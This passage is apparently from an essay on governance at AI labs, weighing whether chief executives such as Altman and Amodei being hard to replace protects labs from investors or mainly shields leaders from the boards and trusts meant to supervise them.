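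Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1989) argued in *Management Entrenchment* that managers have a reason to make themselves expensive to replace, for instance by choosing projects that only they can run well. A chief executive might neglect succession for the same reason. But a shortage of deputies doesn't prove that motive, since OpenAI, for example, lost Simo because she was ill.

The counterargument is that if a mission-minded board can easily replace a leader, investors can too. A chief executive whose staff would also leave can refuse investors who want a faster release, and a famous founder can raise money elsewhere. On this view, a lab that makes its leader replaceable gives up one of its best defences against investors.

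This argument is much weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic, where investors can't choose most of the directors, than it would be at a company whose investors elected the board. Anthropic's founders also have their extra votes, so the company doesn't have to rely on Amodei's popularity to keep investors from taking control. Because investors already can't dismiss the chief executive, being hard to replace mainly protects him from the foundation or trust that is supposed to supervise him.

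A strong leader might not oppose investors. In 2023 Microsoft's job offers helped Altman return against the wishes of a board that answered to no investor. A lab that did depend on one person to resist its investors would need a successor even more, because it might have to raise billions of dollars in the months after that person died.
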